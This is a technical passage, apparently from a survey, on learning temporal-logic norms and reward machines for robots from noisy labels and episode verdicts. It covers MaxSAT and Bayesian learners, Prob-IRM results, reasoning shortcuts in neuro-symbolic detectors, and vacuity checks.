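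Even if the designers remove every false alarm, the labeling function still misses wheelchair users. R1 now fits the records without exception, so the learner returns it with high confidence. The robot then drives past every wheelchair user at full speed, yet its label traces satisfy R1. More records would only increase the learner's confidence. The learner would also have returned R1 if the operators had sped past wheelchair users, because a fast step not labeled "near" doesn't count against the rule.

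Tolerance means forgiving some of the steps that don't fit a rule. It can't help here, since every step fits.

### Accepting a share of wrong verdicts

Designers can limit how much misfit a tolerant learner accepts by setting κ, the maximum share of traces that a formula may misjudge. Gaglione, Neider and colleagues (2021) take this approach in *Learning Linear Temporal Properties from Noisy Data*. They start from Neider and Gavran's exact method and replace its SAT solver with a MaxSAT solver, which can leave some clauses of a logical formula unsatisfied but minimizes their total weight.

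The input is a set of traces, each with a verdict of acceptable or unacceptable. The search works like this:

1. Start with formulas of size 1, where size is the number of distinct parts in a formula.
2. Introduce variables for the unknown formula (which operator or proposition stands at each position, and which parts it connects) and for the truth of each part at each step of each trace.
3. Add hard clauses, which the solver must satisfy. They require the formula to be well formed and its operators to have their usual meanings.
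4. Add one soft clause per trace, which says that the formula agrees with the trace's verdict. With n traces, each soft clause has weight 1/n.
5. Run the solver. If the best formula of this size misjudges no more than a share κ of the traces, return it. Otherwise increase the size by one and repeat.

The method returns the smallest formula whose error is within the limit κ. Gaglione and colleagues tested it on 148 sets of short traces that they generated from common LTL patterns, allowing 15 minutes per set. They then repeated the test after flipping up to 5 percent of the verdicts in each set. The exact method ran out of time on 36 of the original sets and 124 of the noisy ones. With κ at 10 percent, the tolerant method ran out of time on 26 original sets and 40 noisy ones. With κ at 5 percent, which left no slack above the noise, it failed to finish 87 noisy sets. The researchers compared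 running time and formula size, but not how often the search recovered the formula behind the traces.

A flipped verdict represents an onlooker pressing the wrong button after watching the robot, which is a different error from a wrong label. The method treats the labels as correct because it includes them in the hard clauses.

In the operators' records, 3.8 percent of all steps are apparent breaches of R1. If these are independent, 44 percent of perfectly behaved 15-step episodes contain at least one. If half of the training episodes are acceptable, R1 misclassifies about 22 percent of the whole set. With an error limit of 10 percent, the search rejects R1 and moves on to other formulas, which may fit the detector's mistakes.

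The designers could raise the error limit κ, but the learner could then accept rules that miss more of the real exceptions. R2 misjudges nine of the 100 judged episodes from the office, including the six in which the robot interrupted people to warn them about a hazard. With κ at 10 percent, the search stops at R2 or an even simpler rule and treats the six warnings as noise, even if "hazard" is in the vocabulary. The method accepts a separate weight for each trace, so the designers could count a warning ten times, but they would have to know beforehand which episodes are important exceptions.

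### Giving each formula a probability

A Bayesian learner replaces the limit with a model of how the records came about. It gives each formula a prior probability, usually higher for simpler formulas. It multiplies this by the probability of the records if people were following that formula, then rescales the results to add up to one. Shah, Kamath and colleagues applied the idea to LTL in "Bayesian Inference of Temporal Task Specifications from Demonstrations" (2018). In 2019, Kim, Muise and colleagues published a method that Gaglione and colleagues single out for handling noisy data, though it requires templates for the formulas.

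How well this works with wrong labels depends on the model of errors. Take ten steps labeled "near", with the robot slow at six and fast at four. If the learner assumes correct labels and perfect obedience, the four fast steps are impossible under R1, and its probability drops to zero. If the learner knows the detector's error rates, it expects the robot to be slow at 59 percent of such steps under R1. Compare this with the hypothesis that operators ignore people and drive slowly a fifth of the time. The ten steps favor R1 by a factor of

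(0.59/0.20)^6 × (0.41/0.80)^4 ≈ 45

That factor assumes the steps are independent. If all four fast steps come from a single drive past the coat stand, they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four.

The learner also needs accurate error rates. If it assumed a false-alarm rate of 1 percent instead of 5, it would expect 14 percent of the steps labeled "near" to be fast when operators always obey R1. Because 41 percent are fast, it would infer that operators often break R1.

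### How Prob-IRM learns from uncertain labels

Parac and colleagues' method, Prob-IRM, combines tolerance with probabilities for the labels. It learns reward machines rather than LTL formulas, and the agent collects its own records by trial and error. In one task, the agent must fetch coffee and take it to the office on a grid of 108 cells.

The method first converts each sensor report into a probability. Only two of the cells have a coffee machine, so even if the coffee sensor is right 99 percent of the time both on and off those cells, a report of coffee is only 65 percent likely to be correct.

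The program that learns the machine requires definite labels, so Prob-IRM draws ten definite traces from each uncertain one. At every step, it randomly sets each proposition to true or false according to that proposition's probability. It then deletes empty labels and consecutive repeats.

Each distinct trace becomes an example with a penalty, which a candidate machine incurs if it gets the trace wrong. The penalty is larger if the trace occurred often, so likely sensor readings count for more than unlikely ones. It is smaller if there are many examples of the same kind (successful, failed or unfinished), which keeps numerous failures from outweighing a few early successes. ILASP, a program that learns logical rules from examples, then looks for the machine with the lowest sum of length and penalties.

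While acting, the agent keeps a probability for each state of the machine. At the end of an episode it learns for certain whether it succeeded, failed or ran out of time. The error is −log p, where p is the probability the machine gave to the actual outcome. Earlier methods learn a new machine as soon as one episode contradicts the current one, which would mean relearning after every sensor error. Prob-IRM waits until the average error exceeds 0.6, which happens when the typical p falls below about 55 percent. It adopts the new machine only if that machine scores better on the examples.

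An agent that has learned a good route stops producing evidence about other routes, so Prob-IRM also generates examples from the current machine and gives them a quarter of the usual weight. With a sensor that was right 80 percent of the time, adding these examples made learning much faster on the hardest of the ball-touching tasks below.

### What the experiments found

Parac and colleagues used three tasks on the office grid and three in a continuous world where the agent must touch moving colored balls. They set the share of correct sensor reports at 100, 90 or 80 percent. In the main experiments, only the sensor for the first required event was noisy, or the sensors for both coffee and mail where the order didn't matter.

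They compared Prob-IRM with ISA, an earlier method by Furelos-Blanco and colleagues that learns reward machines and assumes the labels are correct, and with a recurrent neural network that used no reward machine.

| Task | Prob-IRM | ISA | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee, then office | Succeeds at every noise level | Succeeds without noise, much worse with it | Never succeeds reliably |
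| Coffee and mail in any order, then office | Succeeds at every noise level | Succeeds without noise, even worse with it than on the coffee task | Fails |
| Places A, B, C and D in order | Succeeds at 100 and 90 percent, worse at 80 | Succeeds only without noise | Fails |
| Red, green and blue balls in order | Succeeds at every noise level | Good without noise, much worse with it | Learns much more slowly |
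| The same balls, with blue at any point | Succeeds at every noise level | Worse with noise | Succeeds, but more slowly |
| Red, green, blue and cyan balls in order | Succeeds at every noise level | Fails even without noise | Makes no progress |

Agents given a correct, hand-written machine did about as well as agents using Prob-IRM, except on the four-places task at the highest noise level. On the coffee task, the agents given the machine learned faster because they didn't have to find it first.

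ISA's results, except those in the last row, are fairly good evidence that a learner of reward machines needs some way to handle wrong labels. Parac and colleagues attribute the failure in the last row to their training setup, which gave ISA too many examples at once, so it ran out of time.

These results also don't separate two causes of ISA's losses. It may have learned a wrong machine, and it used the raw labels to track the machine's state while acting. The second problem alone can be serious. Nodari and Cerutti (2023), in *Assessing the Robustness of Intelligence-Driven Reinforcement Learning*, gave agents perfect hand-written machines, trained them without noise, and corrupted the labels only afterwards. Each error removed one proposition from the label or replaced it with another.

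In one small world, where the agent presses a button and then looks for a cookie, the success rate fell from 100 percent to 84 percent when 10 percent of the labels were corrupted, and to 61 percent when 30 percent were. In another, where a sign tells the agent which symbol to fetch, the success rate was still 97 percent with 30 percent of the labels corrupted. Nodari and Cerutti explain the difference partly by timing. In the second world, an error did the most harm when it affected the first reading of the sign, because the agent then pursued the wrong symbol even if every later label was correct. Every failure in that world happened this way. For a norm with memory, such as the care robot's rule about consent, one mislabeled signal could likewise affect everything that follows. R1 has no memory, so a wrong label affects its verdict only at that step.

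Parac and colleagues ran several harder tests on the office grid. With noise in all three sensors of the coffee task, Prob-IRM did better than the hand-written machine, which ended episodes too early because it kept adding up small probabilities that the agent had already finished. In another test, trained classifiers replaced the artificial sensors. Their average F1 scores ranged from 0.59 for obstacles the agent must avoid to 0.95 for mail. Agents with either machine fell short of the best possible performance, and Prob-IRM did slightly worse than the hand-written machine.

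With 80 percent of reports correct, Prob-IRM learned to visit up to three places in order, but it did worse with four and very badly with five. Long sequences leave the learner with few clean examples, because at that accuracy three independent reports are all right about half the time, and five are all right about a third of the time.

Only 49 percent of the office robot's "near" reports are correct, a lower rate than for any of the artificial sensors in the main experiments. A common shortcut, accepting a report only if its probability is above one half, would reject every "near" report. Parac and colleagues had the same problem with a 90 percent cutoff in a test where 80 percent of reports were correct. The agent learned nothing with that cutoff, but a 70 percent cutoff worked well.

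Every artificial sensor that Parac and colleagues tested was correct in at least 80 percent of its reports. For the office detector to reach 80 percent at the same recall, its designers would have to cut its false-alarm rate from 5 percent to about 1.2 percent. Then 16 percent of the steps labeled "near" would look like breaches, instead of 41 percent.

### Where the tolerance fails

Prob-IRM, like Li and colleagues' Independent Belief Updating, treats labels at different steps as independent, so it can count the same evidence several times. Parac and colleagues saw little effect from this in their experiments.

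Sampling each step's label independently could do more harm in norm learning. Suppose an operator drives the robot past the coat stand at full speed for three steps, and the probability of "near" is 49 percent at each step. Only about 14 percent of the traces drawn from this episode would contain no "near". The others would show a breach of R1, even though, if the three reports share one cause, there is a 51 percent chance that nobody was there.

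The penalties can also permanently rule out a correct answer. Parac and colleagues construct a task in which the agent may go to either A or B. The penalties add up to 10, and a machine with only one route incurs the penalty for the other. Including a second route adds 6 to the total the learner minimizes. The smaller of the two penalties is never more than 5, so the learner always does better by leaving one route out. It can switch between "go to A" and "go to B" forever.

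Parac and colleagues consider endless switching unlikely in practice, because each switch requires more episodes than the last. But the learner still never finds the correct machine, however many episodes it sees, because the penalties depend on proportions rather than totals. The learned machine could leave out a rare exception to a norm for the same reason. Designers can avoid this by making penalties larger relative to length. On the coffee-and-mail task, small penalties produced machines too simple to complete it, while larger ones gave better but more variable results.

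The third limitation they describe arises even without tolerance for noise. If the agent can reach the office only by passing the coffee machine, a learned machine that requires only reaching the office fits every trace. The learner therefore omits the coffee, even if getting coffee was the goal. Noise can accidentally help here, because a missed coffee report breaks the perfect correlation between getting coffee and reaching the office.

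### From coffee deliveries to norms

In all of these tasks, the agent learns for certain how each episode ended. Records of people's behavior usually come without a verdict on each episode, and people sometimes break norms that they accept. The 925 steps labeled "near" would look the same if the detector had been right every time and the operators had slowed down for people only 59 percent of the time. A learner can't tell careless operators from a bad detector using these steps alone, so it needs separately measured error rates.

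The researchers mostly chose the noise in these experiments themselves. They applied the same error rate everywhere and gave Prob-IRM probabilities that matched it. The test with trained classifiers is closer to a real robot's situation, but the task was still delivering coffee on a small grid. None of the experiments used norms learned from human behavior or a detector that fails for one group of people.

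The office robot's designers can start by watching a random sample of the 380 apparent breaches. If most of the recordings show a coat stand, they should repair the detector before trusting any rule the learner returns. If the recordings show the robot hurrying past people, R1 may not be the norm the operators followed.

This check won't find the wheelchair users, because no step involving them looks like a breach. To find them, the designers would have to watch some of the 1,855 steps at which the robot was slow without a "near" label. A random sample of 100 would include about three steps with a wheelchair user on average, with a 6 percent chance of including none.

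## Training detectors from verdicts on whole episodes

To label a one-minute recording by hand, a person has to decide whether each proposition is true at each of its 600 steps. They could instead watch the recording once and judge the whole episode acceptable or unacceptable. If the designers already know the rule, these verdicts contain some information about the labels. For example, if an onlooker says that an episode broke R2, people must have been talking at some moment when the robot spoke. Several recent methods train detectors from such verdicts and a known formula, without labels for single steps.

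### How a verdict reaches the detector

The detector is a neural network that outputs a number between 0 and 1 for each proposition at each step. To train it, the designers need the formula's value to change smoothly with these numbers, so they replace the logical operators with arithmetic. In "product semantics", ¬a becomes 1 − a, a ∧ b becomes a · b, and a ∨ b becomes a + b − a · b. "If a then b" is treated as ¬a ∨ b, and G a is the product of a's values at all steps.

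Take R2, G(talking → ¬speak), and an episode of three steps. Only "talking" needs a detector.

| Step | Robot speaks | Detector's output for "talking" | Value of talking → ¬speak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | yes | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 1 | no | 0.9 | 1 |
| 2 | yes | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The value of R2 is 0.8 × 1 × 0.4 = 0.32. The error is −ln 0.32, or 1.14, if the onlooker accepted the episode, and −ln(1 − 0.32), or 0.39, if the onlooker rejected it. The training program computes how the error would change with each output and adjusts the network to reduce the error. After an acceptance, this lowers the output for "talking" at steps 0 and 2, and after a rejection it raises both. In either case, the error changes twice as fast with the output at step 2, where the detector gave a lower probability that nobody was talking.

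Step 1 gets no correction, because R2 holds there whether or not anyone is talking. The detector therefore learns nothing about conversations from an episode in which the robot never speaks. Likewise, operators who always slow down for people in wheelchairs provide no evidence that "near" should include them. The designers also need some rejected episodes, because if every verdict is "acceptable", a detector that always outputs zero fits every verdict.

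Other methods first translate the formula into an automaton. For R2, the automaton has two states, "kept so far" and "broken", and the program updates the probability of each at every step. In this example the result is again 0.32. The two approaches can differ when a proposition occurs more than once, because product semantics treats each occurrence as independent. If the detector outputs 0.5 for "near", product semantics gives "near or not near" a value of 0.75, although it is certainly true.

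### Learning images from verdicts on sequences

*Time to Reason* (Andreoni, Buliga and colleagues, 2026) tested the direct approach on sequences in which each step showed three small pictures side by side, either handwritten digits or items of clothing. The formula combined up to four temporal patterns, such as "if A occurs, B must eventually follow", and mentioned two to eight classes of picture. The network trained on 800 sequences of 2 to 10 steps. It received one verdict for each sequence and was never given the class of any picture.

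They compared product semantics with two other ways to calculate "and". Gödel semantics takes the smaller of two values. Łukasiewicz semantics adds them and subtracts 1, with a minimum of zero. The figures are averages over ten runs in each of four settings.

| Semantics | Pictures right, 2 classes | Pictures right, 8 classes | Verdicts right, 8 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 99.9% | 89.2% | 96.0% |
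| Gödel | 99.9% | 19.9% | 86.2% |
| Łukasiewicz | 94.9% | 37.6% | 87.7% |

Andreoni and colleagues attribute the differences to how the corrections spread. With Gödel semantics, only one observation per sequence gets a correction, which in the office example would be step 2, since 0.4 is the smallest value. With Łukasiewicz semantics, G over n steps gives no correction unless the average value exceeds (n − 1)/n. For 20 steps, the average must exceed 95 percent, which an untrained network will rarely achieve.

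The Gödel row mostly reflects a failure to learn. The network got 86 percent of verdicts right but recognized hardly any pictures (guessing would give 12.5 percent). Verdicts in this data were easy to predict, and even a recurrent network with no formula got 83 to 88 percent of them right. A balanced test set would have revealed the failure. In another experiment with eight classes, the researchers chose formulas that kept acceptances and rejections in balance, and a network trained with Gödel semantics got only 50 to 57 percent of verdicts right.

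With product semantics, the method was about as accurate as two methods that use automata, and much faster. On 200-step sequences with eight classes, it took 1.6 seconds per pass through the training data, compared with 24 and 33 seconds for the others.

### Learning to act at the same time

A robot can also produce its own training episodes. In *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization*, Pannacci, Fanti and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to follow LTL instructions while it learned what the propositions meant. One environment is a 49-cell grid where five kinds of items, such as an egg, a door and lava, appear in new places each time. The agent gets an image, a formula such as "reach the egg, then the pickaxe, then the door, and avoid lava throughout", and a reward of 1 when it has satisfied the formula or −1 when it has made the formula impossible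 to satisfy.

The detector predicts which item the agent is standing on, and the agent uses the prediction to track what remains of the task. For training, the program replays stored episodes through an automaton for each formula, compares the predicted rewards with the real ones, and corrects the detector. All 10,000 training formulas share one detector. The program keeps an episode only if it ended in a reward or if the detector wrongly indicated that the task was over.

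The next table gives the average reward, where 1 means success every time. The comparison is with an earlier method by Kuo, Katz and Barbu (2020), which also uses no labels.

| Tasks | Pannacci and colleagues | Earlier method | Agent with true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid: reach items in a given order | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Grid: the same with much longer sequences, untrained | 1.00 | 0.43 | 1.00 |
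| Grid: reach items and avoid another | 0.99 | 0.03 | 0.99 |
| Continuous world: reach zones in order | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Continuous world: reach zones and avoid another | −0.01 | −0.01 | 0.00 |

In the last row, even the agent with true labels failed, so the detector, which was more than 95 percent accurate there, didn't cause the failure. On the grid, the detector learned the items within a million frames, a twentieth of the training run. It learned faster on tasks with something to avoid, because breaking the rule immediately produced a reward of −1, while the other tasks gave no feedback until the agent had finished everything. This is encouraging for norms, many of which are prohibitions. An onlooker who objects at the moment of the violation gives the detector more information than one who judges the recording afterwards.

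Pannacci and colleagues assume that exactly one proposition holds at a time. They note that designers can treat each combination of propositions as a separate symbol, but ten propositions would then need 1,024 symbols.

In both experiments, a program computed the verdicts from the true labels, using the same formula that it gave the learner. But people in an office judge by everything they know, and they accepted six interruptions in which the robot warned somebody about a hazard. If the designers train the "talking" detector with R2 and these verdicts, each acceptance counts as evidence that nobody was talking. The detector may then learn that conversations next to a spill don't count as conversations, an error caused by a gap in the vocabulary.

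### Two propositions that can trade places

Suppose the robot gets another proposition, "phoning" (somebody nearby is on the phone), and must keep quiet for phone calls too:

G((talking ∨ phoning) → ¬speak)

The designers train detectors for both propositions from verdicts on this rule. The table shows three ways in which the training could end.

| What is happening | Intended labels | Swapped labels | Everything under "talking" | May the robot speak? |
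|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | none | none | none | yes |
| A conversation | talking | phoning | talking | no |
| A phone call | phoning | talking | talking | no |
| Both | talking, phoning | talking, phoning | talking | no |

All three give the right verdict on every possible episode. The swapped detectors would therefore pass any test that consists only of verdicts on this rule, but comparing their outputs with hand labels would immediately reveal the swap. This kind of failure is called a "reasoning shortcut".

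When the trigger joins k propositions with "or", the propositions are interchangeable, so there are k! ways to assign their names (2 for two propositions, 6 for three and 120 for five). The network starts with random weights, and nothing in the training distinguishes one name from another, so each assignment is equally likely. The chance of getting the intended one is at most 1/k!.

The detectors can err in ways other than renaming, as the column with everything under "talking" shows. For each of the three situations in which the robot must keep quiet, they may output "talking", "phoning" or both. That makes 3^3 = 27 ways to label the four situations, only one of them intended. With three propositions, the same reasoning gives 7^7, or 823,543.

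As long as the robot has only this rule, the mix-up is harmless. The trouble starts when the designers add a rule that mentions one of the two, for example to protect the privacy of phone calls:

G(phoning → ¬near)

With the swapped detectors, the robot backs away from every conversation and parks beside people who are on the phone, yet anyone who reads the two formulas will find nothing wrong with them.

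*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and Teso, 2023) describes a similar case in traffic. A car must stop for pedestrians and for red lights, so a car whose network mistakes pedestrians for red lights still stops whenever it should. If the car is then allowed to cross red lights in an emergency, it will drive at pedestrians.

Marconato and colleagues treat shortcuts as unintended optima of the training objective, so more training won't help. Whether shortcuts exist depends on the formula, the data, the objective and the network's architecture. In the office example, the formula causes the swap, but the data can cause one too. If everyone in the recordings who is on the phone is also in a meeting, even a rule about phone calls alone can't separate the two. They conclude that shortcuts are hard to deal with and cast doubt on how far people can trust and interpret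 such systems; the same doubt applies to norm rules.

### Testing the formula before training

Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco (2024), in *Neural Reward Machines*, call a shortcut "unremovable" when it would remain even if the data included every possible observation. These shortcuts depend only on the formula, so designers can use a program to search for them before recording any images.

In one of their examples, the agent must visit a pickaxe, a lava cell and a door in a grid, in any order. The vocabulary also includes "gem" and "empty cell". A simple search would try all 5^5 = 3,125 mappings from the five symbols to symbols in the same list and keep those that never change the reward. The three required symbols can be swapped among themselves in 3! = 6 ways, and each of the other two can map to "gem" or "empty cell", which gives 2 × 2 = 4 ways. So 6 × 4 = 24 mappings survive, and 23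 of them are shortcuts.

With ten symbols, the simple search would have to check ten billion mappings. Umili and colleagues propose an algorithm they report is about a thousand times more efficient than baseline techniques. Their agents did better than standard deep reinforcement learning without any information about what the symbols looked like. Agents can do well even when they confuse symbols, because one that confuses the pickaxe with the door still collects its reward by visiting both.

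*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) also examines whether exactly one mapping fits, and traces shortcuts to symmetries in the constraints. Suppose four pictures each show a different digit from 0 to 3, and a learner is told only that the first two add up to 1 and the last two to 5. It can swap the digits within each pair, so four mappings fit. If it is also told that the first and third add up to 2, only one mapping fits. Constraints that connect separate groups are therefore especially useful, although some connected constraints, such as those in modular arithmetic, still allow shortcuts.

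Passing such a test is necessary but not sufficient. Umili and colleagues' test assumes complete data, but the office recordings may not include any phone call without a conversation next to it.

### Narrowing down the meanings

The 27 labelings give a rough measure of how much each remedy helps. The count applies if the detectors treat all situations of the same kind alike and the recordings include every combination the rules distinguish.

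| What the designers add to the rule about speaking | Labelings left |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 27 |
| Hand labels for conversations without a phone call | 9 |
| A requirement that the labels preserve enough to reconstruct the situation | 6 |
| Verdicts on the privacy rule | 4 |
| Verdicts on the privacy rule and on a rule about "talking" alone | 1 |
| Hand labels for all three situations in which the robot must keep quiet | 1 |

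Reconstruction rules out labeling everything "talking", because the labels would no longer show whether there had been a phone call. It doesn't rule out the swap, which preserves all the information under the wrong names. Marconato and Teso (2023) discuss the limits of reconstruction and of direct labels in *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*. A real network doesn't treat all phone calls alike, so after training on a few labeled handset calls, it may still label headset calls "talking".

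The privacy rule eliminates the swap, because the swapped detectors now give the wrong verdict on an episode in which the robot passes close to a conversation. The four remaining labelings differ only in whether "talking" holds during phone calls, which affects neither rule. Designers can't invent norms just to train detectors, but they can ask other questions about a whole recording. The answer to "Was anybody on the phone at any point?", for example, is a verdict on F phoning.

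Pannacci and colleagues rely on this remedy. Their training formulas use the five items in many different roles, so a detector that swaps two of them will soon predict a wrong reward. The high scores on the grid suggest that the remedy works, but they didn't train the same detector on a single formula for comparison. Andreoni and colleagues' formulas may have helped in the same way. In the one they print in full, no two classes of picture can be swapped without changing the verdict.

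Direct labels can take less work than one might expect. *Grounding Predicates through Actions* (Migimatsu and Bohg, 2021) obtains them from the names of actions. If a video shows someone picking up a cup from a table, the cup was on the table before and in the hand afterwards. An expert writes down such conditions once for each action, and a program then labels the first and last images of every video. Migimatsu and Bohg estimate that labeling 132,853 videos of people handling objects takes four working days this way, compared with 690 by hand. The dataset already named the action in each video, and the estimate excludes that work.

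The resulting detectors had an overall F1 score of 0.92, but the average over the 35 predicates was 0.65. "In" scored 0.89, "next to" 0.64 and "far" 0.16, which suggests that "near" may also be hard to detect. These scores measure agreement with the inferred labels, because no one had fully labeled the videos. In a simulated world where the true labels were available, detectors trained on 10,000 actions scored 0.96, compared with 1.00 for detectors trained on full labels. With 100,000 actions, the difference disappeared.

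In the office example, "answers the phone" would be a useful action because it changes "phoning" without necessarily changing "talking". The method can't help with features that no action changes, or with two propositions that every recorded action changes together.

*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025), an introduction to reasoning shortcuts, includes direct labels and training on several tasks among the remedies, and adds that being aware of a shortcut helps to mitigate it. Designers can look for a shortcut by training the same network several times from different random weights. If ten networks all give the right verdicts but five label a phone call "phoning" and five label it "talking", the verdicts evidently don't determine what the labels mean, and the designers know which recordings to label by hand. If the intended labels and the swap are the only possibilities and are equally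 likely, the chance that all ten networks agree by luck is about 0.2 percent. Agreement is weaker evidence if the networks share a bias, for example if handsets are easier for all of them to recognize than calls.

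## Finding rules that hold only because they never apply

Engineers who verify computer chips have had tests for vacuity since the 1990s. The same tests can show that R2 holds in the signing office only because the "talking" label never appears there.

### The replacement test

A model checker determines whether every possible run of a mathematical model of a design satisfies a formula. If a run violates the formula, the engineer gets that run to study, but most tools give no further information when the formula holds. The standard example of a formula that can hold without ever applying is G(request → F ready), which requires that a ready signal eventually follow every request. If a mistake in the model keeps requests from ever arriving, the formula holds, but the engineer learns nothing about how the design responds to requests.

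Beer, Ben-David, Eisner and Rodeh formally defined vacuity in "Efficient Detection of Vacuity in Temporal Model Checking" (2001). A formula holds vacuously if some part of it could be replaced with anything else and the formula would still hold.

It is impossible to try every replacement for a part of a rule, but Kupferman and Vardi showed in "Vacuity Detection in Temporal Model Checking" (2003) that if the part occurs only once, it is enough to try the most demanding one. This is "false" if the part is under an even number of negations and "true" if the number is odd. Since a → b means ¬a ∨ b, the trigger a is under one more negation than the arrow notation shows.

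For R2, G(talking → ¬speak), the test goes like this:

1. Check that R2 holds on all the records. If it doesn't, the question of vacuity doesn't arise.
2. Replace ¬speak with "false". An "if … then" with a false consequence is true only when its trigger is false, so the result is G ¬talking.
3. Replace "talking" with "true". The result is G ¬speak.
4. If either of these stricter formulas also holds on all the records, R2 holds vacuously.

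In the five-step trace used earlier to check R1 and R2 by hand, people were talking at steps 2 and 3 and the robot spoke at step 0, so both stricter formulas fail and R2 isn't vacuous there. If the detector had missed the conversation, G ¬talking would hold and the test would show that R2 was vacuous.

The test also works on exceptions. In G((talking ∧ ¬hazard) → ¬speak), "hazard" is under two negations, so the designers replace it with "false" and get R2 back. If R2 also holds on all the records, the robot has never used the exception, so the records give no evidence that the exception works.

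### How often chip designers found it

Beer and colleagues wrote that in the first verification runs of a new hardware design, typically 20 percent of formulas were trivially valid. They added that every case pointed to a real problem in the design, the model of its surroundings, or the formula. Their experience was with chips and hand-written formulas, so the 20 percent is at most a hint of what to expect from learned norms.

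The "always" needs qualifying, because users regard many vacuity results as meaningless, as Kupferman and Ben-David, one of the four, later reported in *A Framework for Ranking Vacuity Results*. Their example is a rule for traffic lights, G(car → F green), which says that a waiting car eventually gets a green light. Many lights turn green at regular intervals whether or not a car is waiting, so the rule holds with "true" in place of "car", and the test reports a light that works perfectly well. An office robot whose motor is too weak to go fast would satisfy R1 in the same harmless way. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Beer and colleagues deliberately left out replacements they thought uninteresting. But when a tool reports many harmless cases, designers start to ignore all its reports.

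Ben-David and Kupferman therefore rank the results. They imagine a random run in which each proposition has a one-half chance of being true at each step, and compute the probability that the stricter formula holds. In an infinite run, this probability is 0 for G ¬request and 1 for G(F ready). The lower the probability, the more alarming it is that the formula holds, so a trigger that never occurs goes to the top of the list.

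For R2, both stricter formulas have probability 0, so this measure doesn't distinguish a missing trigger from a robot that never speaks. That seems right, because in both cases the records contain no occasion when the robot could have broken the rule but didn't.

### Vacuity in recorded signals

A robot's designers usually have recordings instead of a complete model. Dokhanchi, Hoxha and Fainekos (2016) extend the idea to recordings in *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems*. For every "if … then" in a formula, their program checks whether the trigger stayed false the whole time it could affect the verdict. If it did, the recording is vacuous for that part of the formula and isn't a useful test of it.

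In one application, a search program varied the inputs to a simulated automatic transmission and tried to make the simulated car break each of four requirements.

| Requirement | Test runs | Vacuous runs | Runs in which the trigger occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shift from second gear to first and back within 2.5 seconds | 2,000 | 1,989 | 11 |
| After a shift into first gear, no other shift for 2.5 seconds | 2,000 | 1,994 | 6 |
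| If engine speed stays below 4,500, the car doesn't exceed 85 in the first 10 seconds | 307 | 97 | 210 |
| Within 10 seconds the car goes above 80, and engine speed then stays below 4,500 | 2,000 | 1,996 | 4 |

Two thousand tests without a failure sound like strong evidence, but for the second requirement only six of them tested anything.

Even the four remaining runs in the last row may be worthless. The English sentence joins its two halves with "and", while the printed formula has an "if … then" inside "eventually". A car that is slower than 80 at even one moment in the first 10 seconds satisfies that formula, whatever its engine does later. Counting triggers works for rules like R1 and R2, where "always" comes first, but it can miss vacuity in a rule that begins with "eventually".

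People make this mistake when they write formulas by hand. In a survey by Dokhanchi and colleagues, someone with a background in formal logic had to express that a car goes over 100 within 30 seconds and stays there for 20. They wrote "eventually, if the speed is over 100, it stays over 100 for 20 seconds", which no car can violate. If the speed is 100 or less at some moment in the first 30 seconds, the "if" is false and the formula holds. Otherwise, the car is over 100 for all 30 seconds, so it stays over 100 for the first 20.

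A program can find such formulas before there are any recordings. Dokhanchi and colleagues checked 87 formulas that volunteers had written with a graphical tool. Five were impossible to satisfy or impossible to violate, nine had a redundant condition, and five had a part that made no difference. Together these make up 22 percent of the formulas, which is close to IBM's figure but covers different faults.

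### Why learned rules are especially exposed

Norm learners often get only records of good behavior. Roy, Gaglione and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only*, point out that the simplest formula to fit any such set is "true". Adding more good records doesn't help, because a formula that permits too much still fits all of them. E. Mark Gold proved in 1967 that for broad classes of models, including these formulas, no learner can be guaranteed to identify the right one from positive examples alone.

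Records of bad behavior would help, but they are hard to obtain. Roy and colleagues note that for medical devices and self-driving cars, obtaining them could involve injuries to patients and pedestrians. Each available safeguard supplies the missing contrast with bad behavior in a different way.

**Preferring strict formulas.** Roy and colleagues limit the size of the formula. Within that limit, their program starts from "true" and repeatedly looks for a stricter formula that still accepts every record, until no such formula exists. The limit is necessary because, without it, the strictest formula would accept only those records.

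In the signing office, this learner would never return R2, because G ¬talking also fits every record and is shorter and stricter. It would return G ¬talking or something stricter. Such a norm is absurd, since it makes every spoken conversation a violation. But it is easier to catch than a vacuous R2, because anyone who knows the office can see that "nobody ever talks" is false and check the detector.

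**Comparing with random behavior.** Kasenberg and Scheutz credit a rule only if an agent acting at random would break it more than the observed agent does. A random agent wouldn't break R2 in the signing office either, because the "talking" label never appears there. R2 therefore scores no better than "true", and the learner drops it. This keeps a vacuous rule off the list, but the robot has no rule about conversations, and the designers aren't told that one is missing. The comparison also covers only the place where the robot learned. A rule learned among people who speak can pass the comparison there, then stop applying when the robot moves to the signing office.

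The method in *Learning Linear Temporal Properties* learns from unacceptable examples as well as acceptable ones, so a single rejected episode rules out "true". A vacuous R2 fails too, because it can't separate the two kinds of example.

Suppose onlookers in the signing office reject the episodes in which the robot interrupts. The labels for these episodes include "near" and "speak" but not "talking". If the robot never spoke near anyone in the accepted episodes, the learner can return G(near → ¬speak). This rule would protect signed conversations but also stop the robot from greeting visitors. If the accepted episodes include greetings with the same label traces as the interruptions, no formula can accept the greetings and reject the interruptions. The method's guarantee assumes that the examples don't contradict each other like this. The contradiction is still better for the designers than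 the overly broad rule, because it gives them a reason to check the recordings.

**Asking about a distinguishing episode.** A learner can also make up the negative examples and ask a person about them. In *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, Roy and Huang (2026) keep a list of all formulas up to a certain size that fit the answers so far. Their program picks two formulas, generates a trace on which they disagree, and asks the person whether that behavior is acceptable. Each answer rules out at least one of the two.

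To choose between "true" and R2, the program needs to ask about only a one-step trace with the label {talking, speak}. If a person says this trace is unacceptable, that rules out "true", even if no record contains such a moment. In tests with a simulated teacher on 36 target formulas, the program found every target when it compared all the rivals. After ten initial traces, it needed 6.2 more questions on average, or 2.5 when it could ask only about behavior possible in a given environment.

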